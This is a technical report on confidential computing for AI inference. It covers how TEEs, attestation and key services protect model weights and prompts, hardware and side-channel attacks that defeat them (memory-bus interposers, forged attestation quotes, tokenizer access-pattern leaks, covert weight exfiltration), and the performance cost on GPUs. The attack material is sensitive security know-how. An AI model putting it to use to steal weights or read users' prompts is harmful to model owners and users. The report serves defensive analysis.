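Companies differ in how they package the weights. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) proposes encrypting container images, the standard format for distributing cloud software. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes an encrypted disk volume for the company's own product. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* includes a key broker that has the same role as the KMS.

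A model's size can lead to an encryption mistake. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that weights are large enough to exceed a cipher's limits. AES-GCM, for instance, can encrypt about 64 GiB in a single message. The clinic's model is within that limit, but a trillion weights of two bytes each take up 2 TB, which the developer would have to encrypt in at least 30 separate pieces.

The release policy can also be too broad. A quote normally covers what the VM contained at launch, but Kubernetes starts containers afterwards. Confidential AI found that two groups of containers on the same VM would present the same attestation, so either could have fetched the other's keys. Its system therefore gives each workload its own identity before releasing anything.

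*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related weakness. Even though the processor keeps the host out of a confidential VM, a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside it and act with full privileges. The system, EnclaveX, adds a module to the VM's kernel to measure each application. A separate attestation service, itself in a TEE, sends decryption keys only to an application whose measurement it recognises. The VM's kernel also blocks memory dumps, so the administrator cannot use one to copy the keys out of the application.

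Developers must also withdraw approval from old software. If someone finds a flaw in last year's VM image and the policy still accepts that image, an attacker can start it, receive the key legitimately and then exploit the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack.

### Where to keep the key

Access to the weights depends on the KMS, so an attacker who controls it can bypass the confidential VM. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the KMS. The table covers the case where an attacker has taken over the model owner's administrator account at the cloud provider hosting the service.

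| Location of the KMS | What the attacker can do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company's own key service | Edit the access policy, then decrypt the stored weights | The cloud company also has access |
| The model owner's machine, outside that account | Copy the encrypted weights, but not change the policy | The owner must build a secure KMS and check attestation correctly |
| Inside the TEE | Copy the encrypted weights or shut the service down, but not extract the key | The key may be hard to preserve across restarts |

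The cloud company's service is the most convenient because it may already support attestation policies, but the policy is only a setting that someone with control of the account can change. An attacker who compromised an AWS account, for example, could find the encrypted weights in storage, identify the key that protects them and grant themselves permission to use it, all without touching the VM or the GPU. Using this service makes sense for an owner who trusts the cloud company and their own account security, but not for one who wants protection from the cloud company.

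If the KMS runs on the owner's machine, the attacker can still start the approved VM image, which will receive the key. This gains the attacker little if the image cannot export the weights. But the owner's server must accept requests over an outside network, and a mistake in its attestation check could let a fake VM obtain the key.

A KMS inside the TEE generates the key, which never leaves the TEE. The RAND report on model weights effectively requires this arrangement for its top two security levels. However, some confidential VMs have no persistent storage that the KMS could safely use. The operator could keep a VM running permanently and store the key in its encrypted memory, but this makes the system harder to build.

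Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every decryption in all three cases. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the KMS offline except when the service has to load the weights. Encrypted copies of the weights still need protection, because a thief can store them in case the key later leaks or someone finds a way to break the cipher.

### How a client checks the service before it sends a prompt

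After the weights are loaded, the clinic needs its own assurance about the VM before it sends the letter. An ordinary TLS connection may end outside the VM (point 1 of the clinic's example), so the client has to encrypt the letter with a key that only the attested VM can use.

*OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source service that does this on commercially available hardware. The prototype runs in a TDX VM with one H100 and serves Llama-3 8B, which is the same size as the clinic's model. At start-up, the VM generates a key pair and keeps the private key in its memory. It then collects evidence from the CPU and the GPU and sends it to Intel's Trust Authority, which returns one signed token covering the VM and the GPU. A gateway passes this token and the VM's public key to the client.

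The client makes three checks. It verifies Intel's signature on the token, and compares the token's contents with a policy that covers the VM's firmware measurement and debug status and the GPU's model, secure boot and measurements. It then checks that the public key belongs to the attested VM by recalculating

REPORTDATA = SHA-512(nonce ‖ public key)

A SHA-512 hash is 64 bytes long, which exactly fills the field. If the gateway or anyone else has substituted another public key, the hash doesn't match and the client sends nothing. Otherwise, the client uses the public key to agree on an encryption key and sends the encrypted prompt. The gateway forwards the message but can't read it, which resolves point 1. The VM deletes the prompt, the KV cache entries and the request's keys before sending the response.

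Collecting the evidence and getting the token took 2.03 seconds once the system had warmed up, and 3.3 seconds from a cold start. The client's checks took 1.53 milliseconds in total. The gateway can reuse a token for up to five minutes, so the average cost for N requests per token is

(2,032 / N) + 1.53 milliseconds

The prototype generated 88 tokens per second for a single user. At that speed, a 300-token summary takes about 3.4 seconds, and the service can generate about 88 summaries in five minutes. Reusing one attestation token for all of them would add roughly 25 milliseconds per summary, or less than 1 per cent. However, because Intel's service generates the nonce, a reused token shows the client only that the VM passed attestation within the last few minutes.

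The prototype's policy is weaker than its design. The client accepts an "OutOfDate" status, which means the processor's protected software lacks current security updates. Its developers say measurements cover the firmware, kernel and application, but the only VM measurement they list in the client's policy is MRTD, the firmware's hash. If the client checks nothing else, a provider could start the approved firmware with an altered operating system and still pass. The altered system could log prompts or present a report from a GPU in another machine. A production service would also have to check the RTMR registers.

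In EnclaveX, Schambach and colleagues measured an average attestation time of 1.16 seconds over 100 runs for a TDX VM and an H200 GPU. Checking the application added 0.015 seconds. This is faster than OpenPcc, but the two tests are not comparable. The EnclaveX verifier ran on the same host to avoid network delays. The processor was a pre-production model whose quotes the standard library couldn't verify, so the researchers skipped that step. They also skipped any GPU measurements their verifier didn't recognise. Their figure is best read as a lower limit on the time a full check would take.

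Both figures are small compared with the time it takes to prepare a new machine. CENSUS took about 20 minutes to set up its VM on Google Cloud, including installing drivers and libraries.

### Verified code can still leak data

An inference server that copies every prompt into a log still has a valid measurement. Attestation would show the clinic which server it is using, but not that the server is harmless. NVIDIA similarly says that its reference design doesn't protect against vulnerabilities in the application. The clinic therefore needs a reason to trust the software that the reference values describe.

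Publishing the source code lets outsiders look for logging, hidden exports and mistakes, but it doesn't prove that the running program came from that source. The company that compiles the program could add other code, and an attacker who breaks into its build system could do the same without the company knowing.

With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source gets a byte-for-byte identical result. The clinic, or an auditor it trusts, can build the VM image and compare its measurement with the one in the quote. Pattern Labs and Anthropic stress that every stage has to be reproducible, from compiling the program to packaging the final image. If that isn't possible, experts can use analysis tools to compare the compiled program with its source, but this is slower and less certain.

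A public log addresses a different trick, where the operator gives one customer a special version. If clients accept only measurements that appear in the log, the operator has to publish the special version where researchers can find it. *OpenPcc* uses such a log and compares its openness with that of existing services. Outsiders can't fully rebuild Apple's published server images because part of the source and build process is private. Google and Anthropic publish neither the programs nor the source for their designs.

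These measures work only for software whose source is available. For NVIDIA's closed firmware, a matching measurement shows only that the GPU runs a version NVIDIA approved. The software with available source is also large, because an inference server includes a Linux kernel, a Python interpreter and libraries such as PyTorch. A flaw in any of them could expose the letter, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise developers to start from an empty image and add only what the service needs.

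## What the security guarantee assumes, and the attacks on each assumption

The claim that the host cannot learn the clinic's prompts or the developer's weights is the conclusion of an argument with five premises:

1. The processor keeps the host out of the VM's private memory.
2. The GPU and its firmware keep the host out of protected GPU memory.
3. The keys that sign attestation reports stay secret.
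4. The software inside the VM does not give the secrets away.
5. What the host can still observe, such as message sizes, timing and memory access patterns, reveals little.

The security guarantee depends on all five assumptions, so an attacker has to defeat only one. The guarantee doesn't cover availability, because the host can always switch off the server.

### Tapping the memory bus

The processor encrypts a confidential VM's private memory so that someone who taps the memory modules gets only ciphertext. In 2025 researchers published three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that broke this protection using only the ciphertext. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

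*TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for defending against such attacks, traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the way server processors encrypt memory. The processor calculates

C = E(K, a, P)

where P is the plaintext, K the key and a the physical address. Nothing in this formula changes between one write and the next, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. An observer can see when a value recurs, and can sometimes work out what it is if it has few possible values. Traffic to the GPU doesn't have this weakness, because each message gets a new initialization vector.

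Intel's older SGX processors for personal computers varied the encryption with every write. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel gave this up on servers to raise the limit on encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

| Attack | Equipment cost | Systems affected | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | About $1,000 | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon servers (DDR4 memory) | An SGX attestation key |
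| Battering RAM | About $50 | Intel SGX on the same servers, and AMD SEV-SNP | Secrets from protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6, and AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 (DDR5 memory) | The key with which an Intel machine certifies its attestation keys, and signing keys from an AMD confidential VM |

The attacks on SGX matter for confidential VMs because the Quoting Enclave, which signs TDX quotes, is an SGX program.

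All three attacks require someone to open the server and fit the interposer. TEE.fail also requires control of the host's operating system, which a dishonest operator already has. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, puts the time needed at about 15 minutes.

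Intel and AMD both reply that they never promised to stop physical attacks. Intel repeats in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such attacks are out of scope, and it told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. It gives the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, which concerns the technique behind Battering RAM. AMD has made at least one exception, in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, which lists fixes for a physical attack on its security processor even though that attack was also out of scope.

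The manufacturers are right that they did not promise protection against these attacks, and AMD's 2020 white paper already excluded them. But Chuang and colleagues point out that many services use TEEs to avoid trusting the operator, while the manufacturers rely on the operator for physical security.

Reading model weights directly from the bus should be harder than reading a key. AES encrypts blocks of 16 bytes, so each block of the clinic's model contains eight weights and has far too many possible values to guess from repetition alone. But the blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft, which extracted model weights through patterns in ciphertext. With a GPU, the weights pass through the VM's main memory mainly while the service loads them, so an observer has less ciphertext to analyze.

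### Attacks that need only software

A rogue administrator without access to the machine room would need a flaw that software can exploit. Researchers have found several in SEV-SNP.

StackWarp affects the stack pointer, the register that holds the address of a program's current working data. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* explains that a malicious hypervisor could corrupt this register in a confidential VM by changing an internal processor setting. The attack requires administrator rights on the host and a VM running on the other thread of the same processor core, but no equipment. AMD has released fixes.

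An earlier flaw, disclosed in October 2025, concerns the Reverse Map Table, in which AMD's processors record the owner of each memory page. According to *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020*, a notice from the server manufacturer Thomas-Krenn, an administrator could write to the table while the processor was setting it up. The VM's memory might then lose its protection against tampering. The flaw affects EPYC processors from Zen 3 to Zen 5.

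Fabricked, the most serious of these attacks, exploits the way EPYC processors set up memory routing when the server starts. Tom's Hardware reports that it gives a malicious host full read and write access to a confidential VM's memory and lets the host forge attestation reports. Its discoverers, who presented it at USENIX Security 2026, claim a 100 per cent success rate.

A host with full access to the VM's memory also undermines the GPU's protection, even if the GPU has no flaw. The VM's memory contains the session keys for the GPU, so the host could decrypt the traffic between the VM and the GPU. The host could also alter the GPU driver and use it to request data from protected GPU memory.

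Google carried out a more systematic review of Intel's TDX with Intel in mid-2025, described in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026). The reviewers had the TDX module's source code and a test machine. They found one vulnerability that let the hypervisor fully compromise a confidential VM, and four that leaked the module's own confidential memory.

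Much of the review concerned live migration, which moves a running VM to another server without stopping it. Live migration and support for nested VMs added 34,862 lines of code to the module, and every addition to the trusted software creates more places for mistakes. Live migration mainly benefits the cloud company, which can repair its servers without interrupting customers. The review did not cover attacks based on memory access patterns. It also left out a start-up check called MCHECK because the source code was not available.

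Intel has fixed all five vulnerabilities, in versions 1.5.24, 1.5.25 and 2.0.14 of the module, depending on the processor. Google found no evidence that anyone had exploited them against its customers.

Manufacturers can fix software flaws, unlike the memory-bus attacks, and customers can check for the fix. A TDX quote includes a security version number for each trusted component, and Intel can raise the minimum version after a fix. The check protects only customers who enforce it, and the *OpenPcc* prototype does not enforce it.

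### The GPU's boundary has had less scrutiny

None of the attacks above reads protected GPU memory directly or extracts a GPU's attestation key. Gu and colleagues found exposed control data in NVIDIA's design but found no way to read the letter or the weights.

The absence of a known break is weaker evidence of security for the GPU than it would be for the processor, because NVIDIA's firmware is closed. The Google reviewers had the source code when they found five vulnerabilities in TDX. A comparable flaw in the GPU could stay hidden for longer, and it would be serious because the weights are in plaintext in GPU memory for as long as the service runs.

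Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that such a flaw might let the host reach protected memory through the processor, turn debugging features back on, or load onto the accelerator a second program that reads the first program's data. They add that an attacker could plant a flaw by altering the manufacturer's source code or tampering with the hardware on its way to the data centre. NVIDIA's signature would not reveal malicious code inserted before NVIDIA signed the firmware.

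### What TEE.fail implies for GPU attestation

Chuang and colleagues took a key from a fully updated Intel machine and used it to certify their own attestation keys. They could then sign a quote for any computer, including one with no protection. According to the Ethereum forum post, a forged quote with nonsensical measurements passed verification as "UpToDate", Intel's highest trust level.

Chuang and colleagues obtained a genuine GPU report from another computer and presented it as their own. They tested this on two applications built with dstack, a kit for running software in TDX VMs, and both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection. They did not extract a key from an NVIDIA GPU. Reports that the stolen keys can compromise NVIDIA's confidential computing, such as those in SecurityWeek and The Hacker News, refer to keys from the processor.

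This attack works because a remote customer relies on the processor's quote to tie the GPU to the VM. An attacker who can forge the quote can include the hash of any GPU's report and their own public key. The clinic would then encrypt its letter with a public key whose private key the operator holds. A key-management service would release the key that decrypts the weights to the operator in the same way.

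If an attacker steals a processor key, a valid GPU report still comes from a genuine GPU, but the customer can no longer tell whether that GPU is handling their data.

The attacker also doesn't have to tap the server the customer uses, because a key from any accepted Intel machine works, including a machine the attacker bought and opened. Someone who controls only the software of a cloud server could therefore use a key stolen from another machine.

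Customers can defend themselves by restricting which machines they accept. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only processors on a list of those known to be in secure places, or requiring evidence that the machine is in a particular cloud. *Mind the Gap*, a post on the forum of the Ethereum company Flashbots, describes one such location check and mentions Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement, which addresses physical attacks. *TEE Anchor* proposes having an organisation endorse the machine, and notes that an attacker has to install the interposer on the machine itself. These measures help against an outsider with a stolen key, but not against the company that vouches for the machine.

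The premise also depends on the manufacturers, which can certify any key they choose. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, an essay from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Gloria Z (2026) argues that this dependence is the hardest thing to accept about the hardware. A government with power over a manufacturer might demand a certified key, and the customer could not detect it.

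### Leaks through the program itself

An ordinary software bug can expose the weights even when every hardware protection works correctly. The inference server reads prompts from untrusted users, and a bug in the code that reads them could let an attacker use a crafted prompt to run code inside the VM. That code would have the same access to the weights as the server.

The host can attack the program as well, because it carries all the VM's network traffic. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a malicious host can pose as the server that the VM's TLS, key-management or DNS client expects, and send that client malformed replies. If the TLS client fails to check certificates properly, the host can also intercept the exchange with the key-management service.

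Data can leak even when the software has no bug. For example, an administrator might be able to turn on detailed logging with a setting outside the measured image. Gloria Z reports that the security company Trail of Bits, in its audit of WhatsApp's confidential AI system, heavily emphasised incomplete measurement as a source of vulnerabilities. Feature flags, environment variables and start-up arguments can change what a program does without changing the program itself, so a developer has to measure them too or make the program ignore them.

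Every inference service has to send replies, and a compromised server could hide pieces of the model's weights in what look like normal encrypted replies. At the *OpenPcc* prototype's speed of 88 tokens per second, and four bytes per token, copying the 16 GB model would take almost a year and a half. A busy service producing 10,000 tokens per second could leak the same model in less than five days.

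These times apply only if something enforces the limit. An unrestricted 10-gigabit-per-second network connection could carry the whole model out in about 13 seconds. Gloria Z notes that a cable's bandwidth physically limits how much data can leave, whatever the software does. A low cap on outgoing traffic, enforced outside the VM, would protect a large model better than a small one. A model with a trillion two-byte weights takes up 2 TB and would take more than a year and a half to leak at 10,000 tokens per second. The cap works against an intruder who has taken over the VM, but not against an operator who controls the equipment that enforces it.

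Developers can reduce the other risks by restricting which addresses the VM may contact and by keeping the image small and open to audit.

### What sizes, timing and access patterns reveal

Many services send a reply piece by piece as the model generates it. Encryption doesn't hide the length of each piece or the pauses between pieces. Whisper Leak, an attack that Microsoft researchers published in November 2025, identifies the topic of a conversation from these lengths and pauses. The researchers tested 28 models, and for many of them the classifier scored above 98 per cent on a combined measure of precision and recall. Padding the pieces, sending several tokens together and adding dummy packets each reduced the leak, but none removed it. The attack works from anywhere on the network path and doesn't require control of the host.

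A malicious host can learn much more from memory accesses. The processor hides the contents of the VM's memory, but the host can find out which parts the VM uses. This is most damaging in the tokenizer, the program that turns text into token numbers.

Most current language models use byte-pair encoding. The tokenizer splits each word into characters, then repeatedly looks up neighbouring pieces in a table to see whether it can join them. Each lookup reads a memory address that depends on the text, and the table stays in the same place while the server runs. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that an attacker who knows which address belongs to which entry can replay the sequence of lookups and recover the text.

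Lee and colleagues demonstrated this on real hardware with TDXRay, a research tool that traces the memory accesses of TDX VMs. They report that it reconstructed prompts with more than 90 per cent similarity to the originals across several model families. At that level of similarity, the host could read the clinic's letter without decrypting anything.

AMD's *TDXRay*, which concerns AMD's own processors, describes the techniques as known, documented and out of scope for SEV-SNP. It advises developers to use constant-time algorithms, whose steps don't depend on secret data. AMD's *SNPeek* responds similarly to a toolkit that measures such leaks on AMD hardware, and adds that Zen 5 processors have features that address some of them. Tokenizer developers would have to apply this advice themselves, and the steps of a standard tokenizer depend on the text it processes. Constant-time code also has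 limits against a physical attacker, since Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a constant-time program in an AMD VM.

The usual defence is oblivious RAM (ORAM), which shuffles data and adds dummy accesses so that the addresses don't reveal which data the program is using. It is slow when a program makes many small lookups. TDXRay reports that it slowed the tokenizer by 53 to 369 times. Lee and colleagues reduced the slowdown of a standard design to 19.3 times, but users still waited on average 3.1 times as long for the first token. Moving the tokenizer to the GPU, where the host can't see the accesses, made it more than 600 times slower because the work doesn't suit a GPU.

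OTRO takes advantage of the fact that the tokenizer's tables never change. It keeps several copies, each shuffled differently, and reshuffles one copy while the others are in use. It also tokenizes a long prompt in sections, so that the GPU can process one section while the processor prepares the next. Lee and colleagues tested it in a TDX VM with an H100:

| Measure | Result with OTRO |
|---|---|
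| Time to first token, prompts of 2,000 words | 1.8 to 2.1 times the unprotected time |
| Time to first token, prompts of 100,000 words | 2.4 to 4.1 per cent shorter than unprotected |
| Throughput of an 8-billion-weight model under full load | Within 2 per cent of unprotected |
| Extra memory for the tokenizer | 1.2 to 2.4 GB |

The table gives times for three of the four models tested. The fourth, with 4 billion weights, took 1.4 to 1.9 times as long even on long prompts, because the GPU finished its work too quickly to hide the time spent reshuffling. The clinic's letter is short, so its first token might take twice as long to appear, which is still only about a quarter of a second.

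OTRO does not hide the length of the prompt. Lee and colleagues measured how much the length reveals to an attacker who has a list of 20,000 possible prompts. Identifying one prompt takes log₂(20,000) = 14.29 bits. The length alone provides 8.75 bits, which narrows the list to about 46 candidates. The number of lookups would narrow it to about three, so OTRO pads that number until it adds almost no information.

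For prompts longer than 500 bytes, length alone narrows an attacker's list of possible prompts to about two. A real letter would rarely be on that list, but a standard form or a published document might be. A service can hide the exact length by padding requests to a few fixed lengths, but this adds traffic.

Even when the tokenizer is protected, other parts of the server can leak tokens. *SparSEEty* (2026) extracts tokens from servers that save time by using only part of a model for each token. The part used depends on the token, and the host can track it through the VM's requests for memory pages and disk blocks. A developer who adds this optimisation can therefore reintroduce the leak.

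The fifth premise is therefore false for prompts on an ordinary inference server with a hostile host, but it holds better for weights. A model that uses all its weights for every token accesses them in much the same order whatever their values, so the access pattern reveals the model's size and perhaps its layout, but not the values.

### RAND's requirements and three kinds of attacker

RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) recommends its two highest security levels for models whose theft would be dangerous. At these levels, the TEE must resist physical attacks, and the key that encrypts the weights must stay inside it. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise the report, the code in the TEE must also be fixed in advance, audited and signed. The audit must confirm that the code doesn't leak the weights and uses them directly only where the work requires it.

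At the highest level, RAND also recommends a team of experts who search for unknown flaws in every component that protects the weights, including the confidential computing hardware.

Current confidential VMs don't protect against physical attacks on the memory bus, which Intel and AMD both exclude from their threat models. The GPU is harder to tap, but the weights pass through the VM before reaching it, and the key service releases the key based on the processor's attestation quote. Developers can run that service inside the VM and have their own software audited, but they can't have NVIDIA's closed firmware audited.

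How much this matters depends on the attacker. Confidential computing most hinders a remote intruder who breaks into the host over the internet, though this attacker also benefits most from the operator's mistakes. On an ordinary server, the intruder could immediately copy the model weights from memory. On an updated confidential VM and GPU, they would need an unknown hardware or firmware flaw, a bug in the inference server, or control of the key service. The last two are more likely, and developers can take steps against both.

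A rogue administrator has the same control of the host's software, but can keep it for months and delay security updates. A strict attestation policy counters the delay because the key service refuses machines with old firmware, but it doesn't stop the administrator from reconstructing prompts from memory accesses. The weights are safer, unless the administrator has a stolen processor key or can spend long enough in the machine room to install an interposer. A key service that accepts only listed processors blocks a stolen key from another machine.

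A state with physical access defeats current hardware. It can afford far better equipment than the $1,000 interposer, has time to study the machine, and may be able to pressure the manufacturers. Gloria Z considers extracting keys from the memory bus "relatively low-hanging fruit" for countries trying to evade an AI treaty. Confidential computing may add some work, but a developer should assume that the weights are lost once the state controls the building.

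### Whether to rely on it

In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security technologist Schneier (2025) describes attacks on enclaves but still calls them critical to cloud computing. Enclaves separate three roles that a normal cloud combines: one company runs the chip, another secures it, and the customer controls the data. An attacker inside the cloud company then has to defeat the chip's protections as well as the company's own.

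The alternatives are also worse. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for large models, and a contract with the operator doesn't stop an intruder who has taken over the host. Gloria Z adds that a long list of vulnerabilities doesn't prove that an approach is fundamentally broken, since complex systems always have bugs. The TDX review supports this, because the five vulnerabilities it reported had fixes by the time Google published them. An attacker who has to open a server must also get past cameras, locked cages and staff.

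The case against relying on confidential computing is strongest where the operator is the suspected attacker, because the operator controls the cameras and the keys to the server cages. Today's servers will have deterministic memory encryption for as long as they are in use, and *TEE Anchor* reports no realistic prospect of a robust hardware fix as of 2026. A customer who believes the hardware fully protects against the operator may also drop safeguards that would still work, such as choosing where the machine is located or limiting its outgoing traffic.

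Confidential computing is worth using in a data centre whose physical security the customer already trusts, but it is a poor substitute for that trust. It greatly reduces the number of people who can reach the secrets, and it limits what an attacker can do with a stolen administrator password. A developer who installs a valuable model in a client's server room can expect confidential computing to stop casual copying by the client's staff, but it won't stop a client who is willing to open the server and spend $1,000 on equipment.

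## The performance cost on one GPU

Published tests of confidential mode on a single GPU report throughput losses ranging from unmeasurable to 88 per cent. Arithmetic inside the GPU runs at almost its normal speed, so the loss depends mainly on how often the workload sends commands or data between the VM and the GPU. A service that loads its model once and keeps it in GPU memory can lose very little speed, but one that repeatedly moves weights or KV cache in and out can lose most of its speed.

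### How the tests measure speed

A GPU first processes the whole prompt at once, in a stage called prefill, and then generates the reply in steps. A server normally combines many requests into a batch, and each step produces one token for every request in the batch.

Throughput is the number of tokens or finished requests per second across all users. Time to first token is the time from when a request arrives to the first token of the reply, including prefill and any waiting in a queue. Time per output token is the average interval between the tokens after that, roughly the length of one step. The clinic notices both delays when it waits for a summary. Its provider pays for the GPU by the hour and cares more about throughput.

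A paired comparison runs the same workload twice on the same hardware and software, with the protection on and then off. In their B200 study, Asad and Grunseid kept the same disks and GPUs but switched the GPU's confidential mode and the VM's TDX protection together, so their figures include any slowdown of the VM itself. They also restarted the machine between runs, because earlier programs could leave the GPU in a bad state. One early run without a restart showed a 16 per cent loss on a workload that actually loses 2 per cent.

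Percentages can mislead because the same slowdown gives a larger figure for time than for throughput. If a step takes 4.5 ms normally and 6.8 ms in confidential mode, the time rises by about 50 per cent but throughput falls by about a third.

### Where the extra time comes from

*The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) tested the arithmetic separately on a B300, a later Blackwell GPU. Large matrix multiplications ran at 99.8 per cent of their normal speed. A chain of 96,000 multiplications, which the GPU ran without contacting the processor, took 7.04 seconds instead of 7.03. A separate test of GPU memory ran 9 per cent slower, and Yin and Wang do not explain why. The chain also read its weights from GPU memory without a similar slowdown, so slow memory is probably not a general problem.

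The overhead arises at the boundary between the VM and the GPU, in three ways.

Confidential mode adds a fixed delay to every command because commands pass through an encrypted control channel. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per command in normal mode and 15.7 in confidential mode. Waiting for the GPU to finish its work did not take longer in confidential mode.

Encrypting data and passing it through the bounce buffer adds time to every copy, in proportion to the number of bytes. Small copies also have a fixed set-up time, which matters more than their size.

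Confidential mode also prevents copies from overlapping with computation. A normal GPU can copy data in the background while the program prepares the next piece of work. With confidential mode on, a program that requests a background copy has to wait until the copy is done, so the copy time adds to the total running time.

### CUDA graphs and the figure of 185 commands

An inference server may send the GPU hundreds of commands for each step. Most start a kernel, a small GPU program that does one job such as a matrix multiplication. The server can record a series of these commands once as a CUDA graph, then replay the whole series with a single command.

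Asad and Grunseid measured the benefit with a synthetic program that imitates the steps of a 36-layer language model. It sends about 181 commands per step and involves no inference server:

| How the program sends its work | Normal mode | Confidential mode | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One command at a time | 2.64 ms per step | 6.36 ms per step | 2.41 |
| One graph for the whole step | 2.50 ms per step | 2.59 ms per step | 1.04 |

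Real servers rarely capture a whole step in one graph. vLLM, a widely used open-source inference server, splits the graph at every attention layer, so it still sends many commands. Asad and Grunseid propose a simple model for the result:

extra time per step = commands per step × 12 microseconds

They then tested vLLM on a B200 with Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion weights, in batches of eight. Throughput fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. Each step produces eight tokens, so the time per step rose from 8 / 1,772 = 4.51 ms to 8 / 1,179 = 6.79 ms. The 2.28 ms difference matches about 185 commands at slightly over 12 microseconds each.

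Asad and Grunseid calculated the 185 by dividing the measured loss by the extra time per command, and they show no separate count of the commands vLLM sent. Any loss would have produced some number this way, so the 185 does not prove, as they claim, that the synthetic test predicted the real loss down to the individual command. The synthetic test also does not quite support the figure of 12 microseconds per command, which they call a floor. Its extra 3,714 microseconds, divided by 181 commands, come to 20.5 microseconds each.

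Yin and Wang give a different explanation for a similar loss. They ran vLLM on a B300 with a model of 27 billion weights and 128 simultaneous requests, and throughput fell by 26 per cent. Their profile traced 1.545 of the 1.561 seconds of added time to one operation, in which vLLM sets aside memory for a small piece of data and copies it to the GPU. Each copy took 1.39 ms instead of 0.03 ms, and vLLM made six per step. This added about 8.1 ms per step, close to the 8.7 ms rise in time per output token. Yin and Wang also report that sending commands one at a time slowed both modes equally. Asad and Grunseid found the opposite. Their vLLM run without graphs fell from 246 to 127 tokens per second.

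Copying would explain the B200 result about as well. Yin and Wang estimate that setting up a small copy into the GPU usually takes 0.33 ms. If vLLM made the same six copies on the B200, they would add 2.0 ms per step, compared with the measured 2.28 ms. Neither study counted both the commands and the copies in the same run, so the cause is unresolved. Under either explanation, making the server contact the GPU less often should reduce the delay.

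### Lost overlap and how to recover it

After each step, the server has to read the new tokens back from the GPU. SGLang, another open-source inference server, normally does this in the background while it prepares the next step. Asad and Grunseid tested an unpatched version on one B200 with Qwen3-8B, which is the same size as the clinic's model:

| Simultaneous requests | Normal mode, tokens per second | Confidential mode, tokens per second | Throughput lost |
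|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3,828 | 2,513 | 34.4% |
| 32 | 6,931 | 4,534 | 34.6% |
| 64 | 11,137 | 6,805 | 38.9% |

With 64 requests, the time per output token rose from 5.48 to 8.28 ms, and the GPU was busy 57 per cent of the time, down from 74 per cent. The GPU's power draw fell from 687 to 543 watts, but throughput fell by a larger proportion, so each token took about 29 per cent more energy. Asad and Grunseid's conclusion that confidential mode does not affect energy use is therefore misleading for this workload.

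The loss almost disappears when the server already runs without overlap. Asad and Grunseid also tested a 120-billion-weight model whose design forces SGLang to finish each step before it prepares the next. Throughput fell by only 1.7 to 2.8 per cent. The time per output token rose by 0.33 to 0.36 ms at all three load levels, which suggests a fixed delay per step. They estimate this delay at about 11 microseconds, but the increase they measured is about thirty times as large.

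For servers that do rely on overlap, they tested a set of patches. The most important one moves the copy to a separate thread, which waits for it to finish while the server's main thread continues. This cut the time per output token from 8.68 to 5.63 ms, about the same as in normal mode. With all the patches, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-72B lost at most 0.6 per cent of its throughput with 1 to 32 simultaneous requests. The claim that a well-configured B200 loses less than 1 per cent comes from this result.

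The claim has a narrow scope. Across ten other combinations of prompt and reply length, the median loss was 1.2 per cent and the worst was 6.5 per cent. The patched test also used a model nine times the size of the one that lost 34 to 39 per cent. A larger model usually takes longer over each step, so the same delay is a smaller share of the total time. The recovery in time per output token is better evidence that the patch works, although Asad and Grunseid do not name the model used in that measurement. In June 2026 the main inference servers did not include the change as standard.

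Operators can also just switch the overlap off. Yin and Wang tried this in vLLM on the B300, again with the 27-billion-weight model and 128 requests:

| Overlap setting | Normal mode, tokens per second | Confidential mode, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| On (the default) | 4,522 | 3,550 |
| Off | 4,153 | 4,104 |

Turning off overlap speeds up a GPU in confidential mode, although it slows a normal one. This reduces the performance loss against the best normal setting from 21 to 9 per cent, and most of the remaining loss comes from working without overlap. Compared with a normal GPU that also has overlap off, confidential mode adds 0.36 ms per step, the same as Asad and Grunseid measured on a different GPU with a different server.

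Yin and Wang also wrote a patch that moves the wait to another thread. With 512 requests, it raised throughput from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, compared with 6,020 in normal mode. This closed about half the gap. They say the patch recovers up to 92 per cent of the gap, but that figure is the patched server's share of normal throughput. Most of their B300 results come from single runs, because they had to return the hardware before they could repeat them.

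### How fast encrypted copies run

Tan, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *PipeLLM*, measured large copies from the VM to an H100, which gives a comparison for the Blackwell results:

| Study | GPU | Normal mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | H100 | 55.3 GB/s | 5.8 GB/s |
| Yin and Wang | H200 | 55.3 GB/s | 10.0 GB/s |
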